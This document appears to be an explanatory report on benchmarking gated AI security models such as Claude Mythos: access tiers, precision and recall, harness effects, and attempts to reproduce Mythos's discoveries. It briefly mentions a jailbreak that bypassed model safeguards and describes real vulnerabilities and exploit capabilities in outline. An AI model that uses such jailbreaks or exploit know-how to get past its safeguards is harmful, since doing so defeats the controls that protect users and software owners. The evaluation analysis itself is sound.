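# Testing restricted frontier AI models on independent public benchmarks: the case for it, what an invitation can show, and how evaluators get access

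## Restricted models and public benchmarks

A gated model is one that its developer offers only to people or organisations it has checked or invited. Some AI developers gate their strongest models, and everyone else has to rely largely on the word of the vendor, the company that develops or sells the model. Anyone with an account can test a public model on an independent public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with published rules and results, run by someone other than the vendor. Testing a gated model this way requires access from the developer.

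Benchmark maintainers can issue a standing invitation, which is a public offer to test any vendor's tool at any time under stated rules. This raises two questions. The first is whether vendors should submit restricted models at all, since the reasons for restricting a model may also be reasons not to give it to a tester. The second is how much it shows about a model or its vendor if the vendor doesn't accept the invitation. Both questions became pressing in computer security in 2026, mostly because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models.

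### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven organisations as the first outside users, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

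Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its ability to break into software to its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Over a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's own developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Because attackers could use such a model to find the same flaws, Anthropic wanted the owners of the most important software to patch it first, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release models of the same class later, once it had safeguards that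 could block their most dangerous outputs.

Access widened in early June, when about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, joined the first 50 or so, as Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) records. Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not list who was in a position to test the model. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

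On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public, alongside Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. It suspended both later that month, which shows that even vetted users can lose access to a gated model at short notice. The US government had imposed export controls after a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safeguards) came to light, and the models were back by 1 July, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

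In August, Anthropic gave business customers a more indirect kind of access to Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns findings and suggested patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Customers receive the results but cannot prompt the model. Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger lies in direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model.

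On 6 October, Anthropic announced the present three tiers of access in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and moved Glasswing members into the highest. It launched the current models, Claude Fable 5.2 for the public and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, described Mythos 5.2 as limited to authorised organisations. But under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an independent researcher with a paid plan and a government identity document can apply for the lowest tier, which includes Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days. Evaluators may therefore be able to get access through the programme, though Anthropic designed it for defenders.

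Approval is still at Anthropic's discretion. The grounds for refusal it listed in October include a main business outside defence, an identity it cannot confirm, and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI reached a similar system more gradually. It announced plans for tiered access to its models' security skills in December 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), and reported that the models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking problems, had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. A pilot followed in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version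 of GPT-5.4 further trained for defensive work and less likely to refuse it. It was also expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

OpenAI announced that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had received GPT-5.4-Cyber for evaluation. In December, the company had written that it hoped for "an ecosystem of independent evaluations". So it does not object to outside testing in principle. But testing by arrangement with a government institute differs from a public benchmark, which gives every tool the same tasks under rules that anyone can read.

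The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access. Its lower tier, Blue, gives no access to the specialised Cyber models, so an individual researcher who can apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2 has no ordinary way to get GPT-6 Cyber. The table shows who could apply for what under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules in early December 2026.

| Company and tier | Who can apply | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|
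| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2, for work such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Mythos 5.2, also for authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Mythos 5.2, also for high-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
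| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, no Cyber models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations only | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with a separate approval |

### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable can be offered to the public because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for risky requests. When a classifier flags a security question put to Fable 5.2, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead, which is called fallback.

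For most work this hardly matters. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. Testing Fable can therefore show a lot about how well Mythos writes ordinary software. In security, the two products perform very differently. When Anthropic ran offensive security tests on Fable 5 with the classifiers on, in a mode that blocked flagged requests outright, it made no progress on the tasks.

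Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes a benchmark table whose Fable 5.2 column lists scores of 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a security test, and 89.6% on another called CVE Rediscovery. Small labels that are easy to miss mark both as results for Mythos 5.2. A customer who buys Fable because of those scores will not get that performance. Before running a benchmark, evaluators have to decide whether they are measuring the model or the product that customers can use.

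Anthropic also adjusts the safeguards on Mythos to the user's level of approval, so two vetted testers may be able to do different things with Mythos 5.2.

### What a benchmark measures

Suppose the code in a test set contains 100 security flaws, planted or already known. A tool examines the code and files 50 reports. Forty describe real flaws and ten are false alarms. Precision is the share of reports that describe real flaws, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the tool found, 40 out of 100, or 40%.

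A tool can score well on recall and badly on precision, or the reverse. If a second tool filed 400 reports on the same code and 90 of them were right, its recall would be 90% and its precision 22.5%, and someone would have to read 310 false alarms to find the 90 correct reports. A large team with time to sift through them might still prefer it, but a volunteer who maintains a project at weekends probably would not.

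Measuring recall also requires knowing how many flaws the software contains, which nobody knows for live software. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic. That count is impressive, but it isn't enough to calculate precision or recall. Both require test code with an answer key, which public benchmarks for security tools, such as RealVuln, are designed to provide.

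Who runs the test also matters. A result is vendor-run if the vendor ran the test itself, even on tasks somebody else wrote, and evaluator-run if the vendor gave an outside evaluator access to run it. The CyScenarioBench figures show why readers might want evaluator-run results. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* has a table that lists that model's score of 76.3% beside 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which is also gated. According to a footnote, each lab's scores are based on different tasks, so the 15-point gap may reflect the models, the tasks or both.

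Even when the tasks are identical, a score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and budget during a test. The claim that a model can play Pokémon, for example, means little unless readers know how much the harness helped. In Anthropic's tests with the video game Pokémon FireRed, earlier Claude models struggled even when the harness supplied extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots.

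Finally, a test loses its value if its answers were in the model's training data. Some evaluators therefore keep a held-out test set, a group of questions they never publish. However, this means outsiders cannot check those questions for mistakes.

### The calls for outside testing

Requests for independent scrutiny of Mythos Preview began within days of its launch. On 10 April, Mehmet Yilmaz, a member of the security community writing as cablepull, addressed *Open Letter* (cablepull, 2026) to Anthropic and the other leading AI laboratories. Yilmaz argued that if the danger was real, universities and standards bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology should have helped to verify it before a consortium of very large companies got the model.

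The letter has one signatory, and its description of Glasswing as "pay to play" fits badly with a programme that began by giving out credits. Its demands are more useful. Yilmaz asked for "predefined protocols everyone can see before the scores are announced", shared challenge problems and harnesses that other people can rerun, which together come close to describing a public benchmark. Yilmaz also said that nobody was asking for live exploits in a blog post. Most of the letter, however, is about control. Yilmaz accepted, for the sake of argument, that Mythos Preview was as capable as Anthropic claimed, but wanted independent evidence that its safeguards would hold when it worked on its own for long periods, which a bug-finding score would not provide.

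Some outsiders were content to wait, including the developer Simon Willison, who thought the restriction a reasonable trade-off but observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is also a great way to build buzz. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) also found the OpenBSD patch of 25 March and traced the history of the surrounding code, which was indeed 27 years old. This is decent evidence that the flaw was real and old, but it could not show how many false reports the model had produced.

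That missing number was the main complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie that appeared ten days after the launch. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* compared Anthropic's examples to a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that its security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time, but that figure does not show how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Schneier and Lie were in effect asking for the model's precision. They had reason to worry about it, since researchers working with similar models had found that AI which catches nearly every real bug also reports plausible-sounding flaws in code that is already fixed.

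They saw Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back as a sign of seriousness, did not accuse the company of bad faith, and did not want the model to be widely available. They called for internationally coordinated independent auditing, compulsory publication of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. A public benchmark could make some of those figures available without waiting for a law, but the auditing and the funded access need institutions and money.

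In June, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) disputed the common view that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, calling it "just not true". Schneier objected that Anthropic refused to release details and expected people to trust it. A week later, a reader named Chris Drake replied under the post that, without the unreleased data, Schneier could not know the claim was false either.

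## What can be learned about a restricted model without a shared test

Drake was right that outsiders lacked the data to settle the argument in June, but they had other evidence. Anthropic had published its own scores and a few of the model's best discoveries. Several companies with access had described their experience, and other researchers had tried to find the same flaws with models that anyone can use. A buyer usually wants to know how Mythos compares with other tools on the same work, which none of this evidence shows directly.

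### Anthropic's own scores

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published on launch day, compares the model with older Claude models on two in-house tests. The first tested how well the models could write exploits, code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Writing an exploit is a separate skill from finding the flaw. Anthropic had the models attack flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

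For the second test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets, all fully patched.

Anthropic gave all its models the same tests, and a gap of 181 to 2 is too large to be luck, so these results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at exploits than Opus 4.6. But Anthropic didn't report scores for any OpenAI model on these tests, and outsiders can't rerun them or check whether the set-up happened to suit the newer model.

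The results also reveal more about attack than about defence. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Mythos's ability to build complete attacks had concerned them most in internal testing. Exploit scores therefore bear directly on the decision to restrict the model, but a company that wants to fix its own code cares more about how well the model finds flaws.

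### Showcased discoveries

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws mainly by the previously unreported ones it discovered. Carlini and colleagues explained that the model had mostly saturated the existing benchmarks, scoring so close to the maximum that the benchmarks could no longer distinguish it from other strong models. A model may also have seen known flaws in its training data. It can't have memorized a flaw that nobody had reported, so finding one shows that it can do more than recall known flaws.

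Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then worked through different files, running the program to check whether suspected bugs were real. A final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial.

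The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw shows how subtle the results could be. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can acknowledge the pieces that have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but never checked the start. An attacker could therefore send a start value about two billion positions away from the real data. The arithmetic then overflows, and the value passes as both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far, which should be impossible. OpenBSD deletes the only entry in the list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes.

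Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and also found several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues pointed out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The discovery proves that Mythos Preview can find a flaw this difficult, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so or whether a cheaper model would also have found it in a thousand attempts.

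Outsiders could inspect very few of the discoveries anyway. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities by the launch, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unpatched ones, Anthropic published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Once the document is public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. This stops a vendor from making up discoveries afterwards, but readers can't tell whether the flaw is real until the document is published.

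### Reports from Mozilla and Cloudflare

Organisations with access can report on their own code, which they know better than Anthropic does. In an April announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla credited Opus 4.6 with finding 22 security-sensitive bugs fixed in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla bases the high rating on crash symptoms and doesn't usually build an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the bug.

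Mozilla credited the twelvefold increase between the two totals to both better models and much better techniques for using them. After fixing the first bugs that Anthropic sent in February, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness, ran it on many machines at once, and connected it to the system that removes duplicates and tracks fixes. Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness would require a result for Opus 4.6 run through the finished system on the same code, which Mozilla's account doesn't include.

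The account does break down the 423 security bugs that Mozilla fixed in April. Besides the 271 from Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, another third came from other models in the same system, and the rest came from older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program many random inputs. In total, Mythos Preview found roughly 300 bugs and the other models found fewer than 40. The difference is suggestive, but Mozilla didn't report how long each model ran, and once it had fixed a bug that Mythos Preview found, no other model could find it.

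Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and sells security services, came closer to a fair comparison. It used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and ran other leading models through the same harness. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Cloudflare, 2026) reports that the other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs". They tended to describe a bug thoughtfully without proving that anyone could exploit it. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack, write the code for it and run that code to check that the attack worked.

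This also made its reports quicker to judge. Cloudflare tunes its harness to over-report because it prefers false alarms to missed flaws, but it found that Mythos Preview hedged less and gave clearer steps for reproducing a bug. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic put Cloudflare's total at 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with a false positive rate that Cloudflare's team considered better than that of human testers. Neither company published the rate. Cloudflare also chose not to benchmark the model because it considered it a different kind of tool, so its comparison gives no figure more precise than "a fair number."

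### The curl scans

The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, signed a contract for access in April but was never given access, and eventually accepted an offer from someone who had it to run the scan. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) says that the curl security team agreed with one, which it rated low in severity. Three were false positives about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. By the maintainers' count, the list's precision was therefore 20%. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, with barely any false positives among them.

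Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he said the model might do better on other code. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and the easy bugs were gone. The number of flaws a tool finds depends on how many there are to find. A tool that catches half of all flaws will report 271 in a program that has 542, and one in a program that has two. The Firefox and curl results could therefore come from the same very good model.

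But curl had more than two flaws left. Stenberg had scheduled the fix for version 8.21.0, which came out in June and closed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 low, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. One had been in the code for 25 years. If all 18 were already there when Mythos scanned the code in May, the scan found one of them, a recall of about 6% on the flaws known by the end of June. The comparison is harsh, since many researchers contributed to the 18. AISLE, a company that sells AI security scanning, found the most, and AISLE (2026) claimed six.

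A similar case began on August 24, when Stenberg posted that Mythos couldn't find any more problems in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security also showed an empty list. AISLE then submitted 29 reports, and within days the curl team had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Stanislav Fort works for AISLE and was promoting its product, but the empty result was public before AISLE's scan, and curl's maintainers decided which reports were valid. In October, Stenberg announced fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

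An empty report from Mythos is therefore weak evidence that code is safe. It is harder to judge whether AISLE's system is better, because it searched the code after the curl team had dealt with everything Mythos reported. It could only find flaws that Mythos had missed, while Mythos had no chance to find flaws that AISLE missed. Fort's headline score of six to zero depends partly on that order.

### Anthropic's disclosure dashboard

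Schneier and Lie had wanted to know how often Mythos was wrong. Anthropic has since published part of the answer for open-source software, on a dashboard that follows each finding from the model's first report to the patch. The version that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November shows these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates reported by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
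| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Disclosed to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The estimated precision of 94.2% is high. In May, Anthropic had reported 90.6% for the 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers also rated 62.4% of those findings high or critical. So most of the reports were real, but more than a third of those the model rated high or critical were less serious or wrong.

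Neither percentage necessarily holds for all the candidates. The firms have reviewed about one in six, and these aren't a random sample because Anthropic gives priority to the most severe. More than 3,000 of the disclosed findings went to maintainers without outside review. The totals also cover all Claude models, so Mythos's own precision can't be calculated from them. Recall is unknown, as it is for all live software.

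Anthropic counts a real bug as valid even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because it falls outside the threats the project tries to guard against. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slow measure of impact. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the disclosed findings by November. The share is low partly because maintainers are overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

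In November, curl's results showed how much precision can depend on what counts as a correct finding. The project had joined OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source code, and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reported that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities and called 36 "just bugs". Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug does. Stenberg noted that curl had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. He also didn't know which model the service uses, so the result can't be attributed to Mythos.

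### Repeating the discoveries with public models

Once the flaws that Mythos found have been patched and published, anyone can test a public model on them. If public models find them too, the case for restricting Mythos looks weaker. Within ten days of the launch, companies had tried this and reached opposite conclusions, mostly because they gave the models different tasks.

Fort made the simplest attempt in AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, using one of Anthropic's main examples, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. The server copies up to 400 bytes of login data from the network into a space with only 96 bytes free, without checking that the data fits, so an attacker can overwrite other parts of memory. Fort gave eight models the function containing the flaw, told them that it handled data from the network and that the length came from the packet, and asked for a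 security assessment. All eight detected the flaw, including a small open model that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One open model, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the full chain of errors and another identified part of it, but Qwen3 32B described the code as robust, even though it was given only the relevant code.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave the patched FreeBSD function to one of the successful models, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check with six models, three times each, and added the results to the article. All six found the flaw in the unpatched code every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b judged the patched code safe every time, while three models wrongly reported a vulnerability in all three runs. A model that calls all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight on the original test, so detecting the flaw was much weaker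 evidence of skill than it first seemed.

Fort had made clear that the experiment didn't show small models finding such flaws on their own in a large codebase. Fort argued that a good system can do the searching and a cheap model can then do much of the analysis. Fort also acknowledged that Mythos had found a way to deliver the FreeBSD attack code, which was too long for the 304 bytes available, by splitting it across 15 separate requests. When Fort asked the other models how to get around the limit, none suggested this, though several proposed other approaches, which AISLE didn't test.

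Semgrep, another security company, made the search part of the task. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), its researchers gave five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. In 80 runs, eight per model for each flaw, no model fully identified either flaw. In three runs, a model named the right function as its main finding and explained part of the problem. The models did much better when given only the function, which suggests that AISLE's test left out the hardest part.

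Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* covers five cases, with three runs per model. Vidoc, which also sells security tools, took a middle approach by having the model divide the file into chunks and then sending a separate agent to examine each one. The agent that found the FreeBSD flaw was working on chunk 30 of 42, which was 58 lines long, but could look elsewhere in the code to check its ideas. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw and one in the cryptography library Botan in all three runs. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. On FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library, both models came close to the problem but did not identify it.

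Semgrep and Vidoc used two of the same models on two of the same flaws, so their results can be set side by side:

| Test | Opus 4.6, FreeBSD | GPT-5.4, FreeBSD | Opus 4.6, OpenBSD | GPT-5.4, OpenBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, whole file | Right function in 7 of 8 runs, but not as the main finding | Partly explained in 2 of 8 | Missed in all 8 | Right function in 2 of 8, but not as the main finding |
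| Semgrep, function only | Partly explained in all 8 | Partly explained in all 8 | Fully explained in 1 of 8, partly in 7 | Partly explained in all 8 |
| Vidoc, file in chunks | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 | Found in 3 of 3 | Missed in all 3 |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time in one test and found it every time in another. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the harness, the prompts and the scoring. Semgrep gave full marks on FreeBSD only if a model named the 304-byte overflow or the limit behind it, and none did, even when given the function. Vidoc scored more leniently, accepting any answer that reached the same root cause. It also didn't report how many false alarms the other chunks produced, so we can't tell how much reading it would take to find the right report.

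Eight runs are also very few. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a flaw each time it reads the file, it has a 66% chance of missing the flaw in all eight runs (0.95 to the power of 8), but it would almost certainly find it at least once in a hundred. Anthropic had searched OpenBSD with about a thousand runs, spread over many files. Semgrep showed that public models don't find these flaws reliably with a simple prompt, but without access to Mythos it couldn't test whether Mythos does.

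None of the three companies had a public model build and run a full exploit. Vidoc said it hadn't tried to reproduce Anthropic's FreeBSD attack, and AISLE only asked its models to describe one. All three also sell security products that they argue matter more than access to any particular model, which is a reason to look closely at how they designed their tests. However, all three published enough about their methods for others to spot the weaknesses.

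### Tests built from one model's successes

In late May, a developer built a small benchmark from nine bugs that Mythos had found and Anthropic had disclosed. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, gave each model the affected file from before the fix, some basic tools and no hint about what to look for. Several models, including GPT-5.5 and a small open model from Google, found four of the nine. The developer had expected the models to do better, and warned that the results were "not proof of anything" because almost every model had only one run per bug.

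The test's only purpose was to find out whether other models can do what Mythos does. The best of them scored four out of nine. That score isn't comparable with Mythos's nine out of nine, which was guaranteed because the test included only bugs Mythos had found.

A test built from the flaws that one model found can be misleading. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and Mythos and a rival model each find 40 of them, but only 16 are the same. The two models are equally good, each with a recall of 40%. A test built from the 40 flaws Mythos found would give Mythos 100% and the rival 40%, because the rival found only 16 of them. A test built from the rival's 40 flaws would reverse the scores. Neither test would show that the models are equally good, or that 36 flaws were found by neither model.

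*Will It Mythos?* had a second filter, with the opposite effect. The developer kept a bug only if Claude Opus could recognise it when pointed straight at it. This is a sensible way to remove badly documented cases, but it also removes bugs that are too hard for a public model to understand. If 10 of the 40 flaws in the example were too hard in this way, and the rival had found none of them, removing them would raise the rival's score from 16 out of 40 (40%) to 16 out of 30 (53%).

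With more runs, such a test could compare public models with one another on this kind of bug, and if a public model finds one of the nine, Mythos isn't the only model that can find it. But the test can't measure the gap between public models and Mythos. The tests by AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc have the same limit, because they all started from flaws that Anthropic had chosen to publicise. A fair comparison needs flaws selected without regard to which model found them.

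### Pooling the public benchmarks

Mythos Preview already had scores on a number of security benchmarks, some from outside evaluators and some from vendors, but different models had been tested on different benchmarks. In June, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index to put all the models on a single scale, then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It treated an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview separately from the stronger version that Glasswing partners received in April.

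The April version reached its score about seven months earlier than a model on the trend line would have (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so the size of its lead is uncertain but unlikely to be zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5 months). The two models had looked similar on older benchmarks because both scored close to the maximum, and the gap became visible on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench.

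Pooling makes the result less dependent on any single test, but it can't correct errors in the scores themselves. Some scores came from the developers' own reports, and one from a chart by the security company XBOW that Epoch AI couldn't check further. The researchers also had to make judgements. For example, they treated 65% as the highest possible score on the ExploitGym benchmark, because its creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required attack. They found that any limit of 50% or more gave similar results.

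Most of the fifteen benchmarks measure exploit writing, so the seven months apply to that skill. Anthropic's own tests and Cloudflare's comparison of several models in one harness are consistent with this result, and even Fort thought that Mythos stood out at writing exploits. The evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in this skill is therefore fairly strong, although much of it comes from Anthropic and its partners.

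Epoch AI had no comparable index for finding flaws, because it knew of no unsaturated benchmark that measured how well models find vulnerabilities in source code. Instead, it looked at the number of high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just begun to give out its Glasswing usage credits, and OpenAI was funding similar work. A team that spends ten times as much on searching will probably find many more flaws, even with last year's model.

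Epoch AI also treated the curl scan as evidence, though it counted four false positives, while Stenberg had counted three and classed the fourth finding as an ordinary bug. It concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models had been very good too. Mythos Preview probably stood out because it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws matter. The high share of valid findings on Anthropic's dashboard is consistent with fewer false alarms, but the dashboard mixes Mythos with other Claude models and doesn't show what the searches cost. It is still unclear how much more Mythos finds than another model on the same budget.

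## The case for measuring every tool on the same test

Anyone can benchmark Claude Opus 4.8, a public model, and its results vary widely. It found 62.4% of the known flaws in Appen's *Security Benchmark* and 52% of those in RealVuln, a set of insecure Python applications. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) tested it on a codebase chosen for the web-hosting company Vercel, where it found 5.6%.

All three figures may be right, because the code, the prompts and the rules for counting a flaw as found differed each time. But they show that a buyer can learn little from a single score on a vendor's private test. If a vendor reported that its gated model had found 60% of the flaws in some codebase, the model might be ten times as good as Opus 4.8 or slightly worse. To compare two tools, a tester has to give them the same code, check their reports against the same list of real flaws, and score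 both by the same rule.

### The code, the answer key and the scoring rule

Tools look good when they are tested on easy code. *Unsafe Code Detection Benchmark* (Konstantinov and Iarlykanova, 2025) reports detection rates of 80–100% on the OWASP Benchmark, a synthetic test, for conventional scanners, which compare code with a fixed set of rules. On RealVuln, three well-known scanners of this kind each found less than a fifth of the flaws.

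Agreeing on which flaws are real is hard. Two scanners with the same bad rule will make the same mistake, so agreement between tools doesn't establish that a finding is real. In *CandyShop*, Cankurt ran 12 open-source security tools and ranked them, then withdrew the ranking for this reason.

Snyk (2026), which sells a code scanner, used that scanner's findings as the reference list for a test of Claude. Claude also reported 161 distinct problems that weren't on the list. Of these, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs, which suggests that many were false alarms, but 22 appeared in all five. Some of those 22 may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but the scanner's own findings can't be used to check. Snyk sensibly presented the results as a study of repeatability and didn't name a winner. Appen prepared its answer key more carefully. Two reviewers examined the code separately,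 and an adjudicator resolved their disagreements and looked for flaws that both had missed.

Reviewers also have to check how serious each flaw is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings whose severity ratings people reviewed. The model had overrated 13 and underrated one, so a team that worked through its list in order of severity would have started with some of the wrong bugs.

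Even with the same code and the same answer key, the rule for matching reports to flaws can decide the result. *Proof, Not Promises*, from the payments company Block, gives an example. After an outsider reported a flaw in one of Block's web applications, the company tested whether the scanner CodeQL should have caught it. Its engineers listed the places where the flaw appeared, used that list as the answer key, and ran CodeQL with three sets of rules. Recall was 0% each time. The reports showed that CodeQL had found the flaw in every run but had placed it in a small shared module that wasn't on the list. When the engineers added those lines to the answer key, recall rose to 100% without a new scan.

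Block was right to correct the answer key. But a vendor that examines its own tool's misses this carefully, and its rivals' less so, will raise its own score without changing the tool.

### Vendors that set their own tests

A vendor that designs its own test makes dozens of choices about the code, the answer key and the scoring rule, and it profits if those choices favor its product. Endor Labs, Fluid Attacks and DeepSource all sell code scanners, and each has published a comparison with AI coding agents in which it came out ahead. Fluid Attacks reported that its scanner caught 72% of the real vulnerabilities, while the coding agents caught less than 10%.

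DeepSource's result is the easiest to trust because the company released its raw data and used a public test that somebody else had built from 165 real flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. It scored itself at 84.5% overall, against 80.5% for the runner-up.

A vendor can come first in its own test without being dishonest. It builds its scanner to catch the flaws it thinks matter most, and tests for those flaws. It also has little reason to publish a test that it lost. If ten vendors with equally good scanners each ran an honest test and published only when they won, every published test would show its owner in first place.

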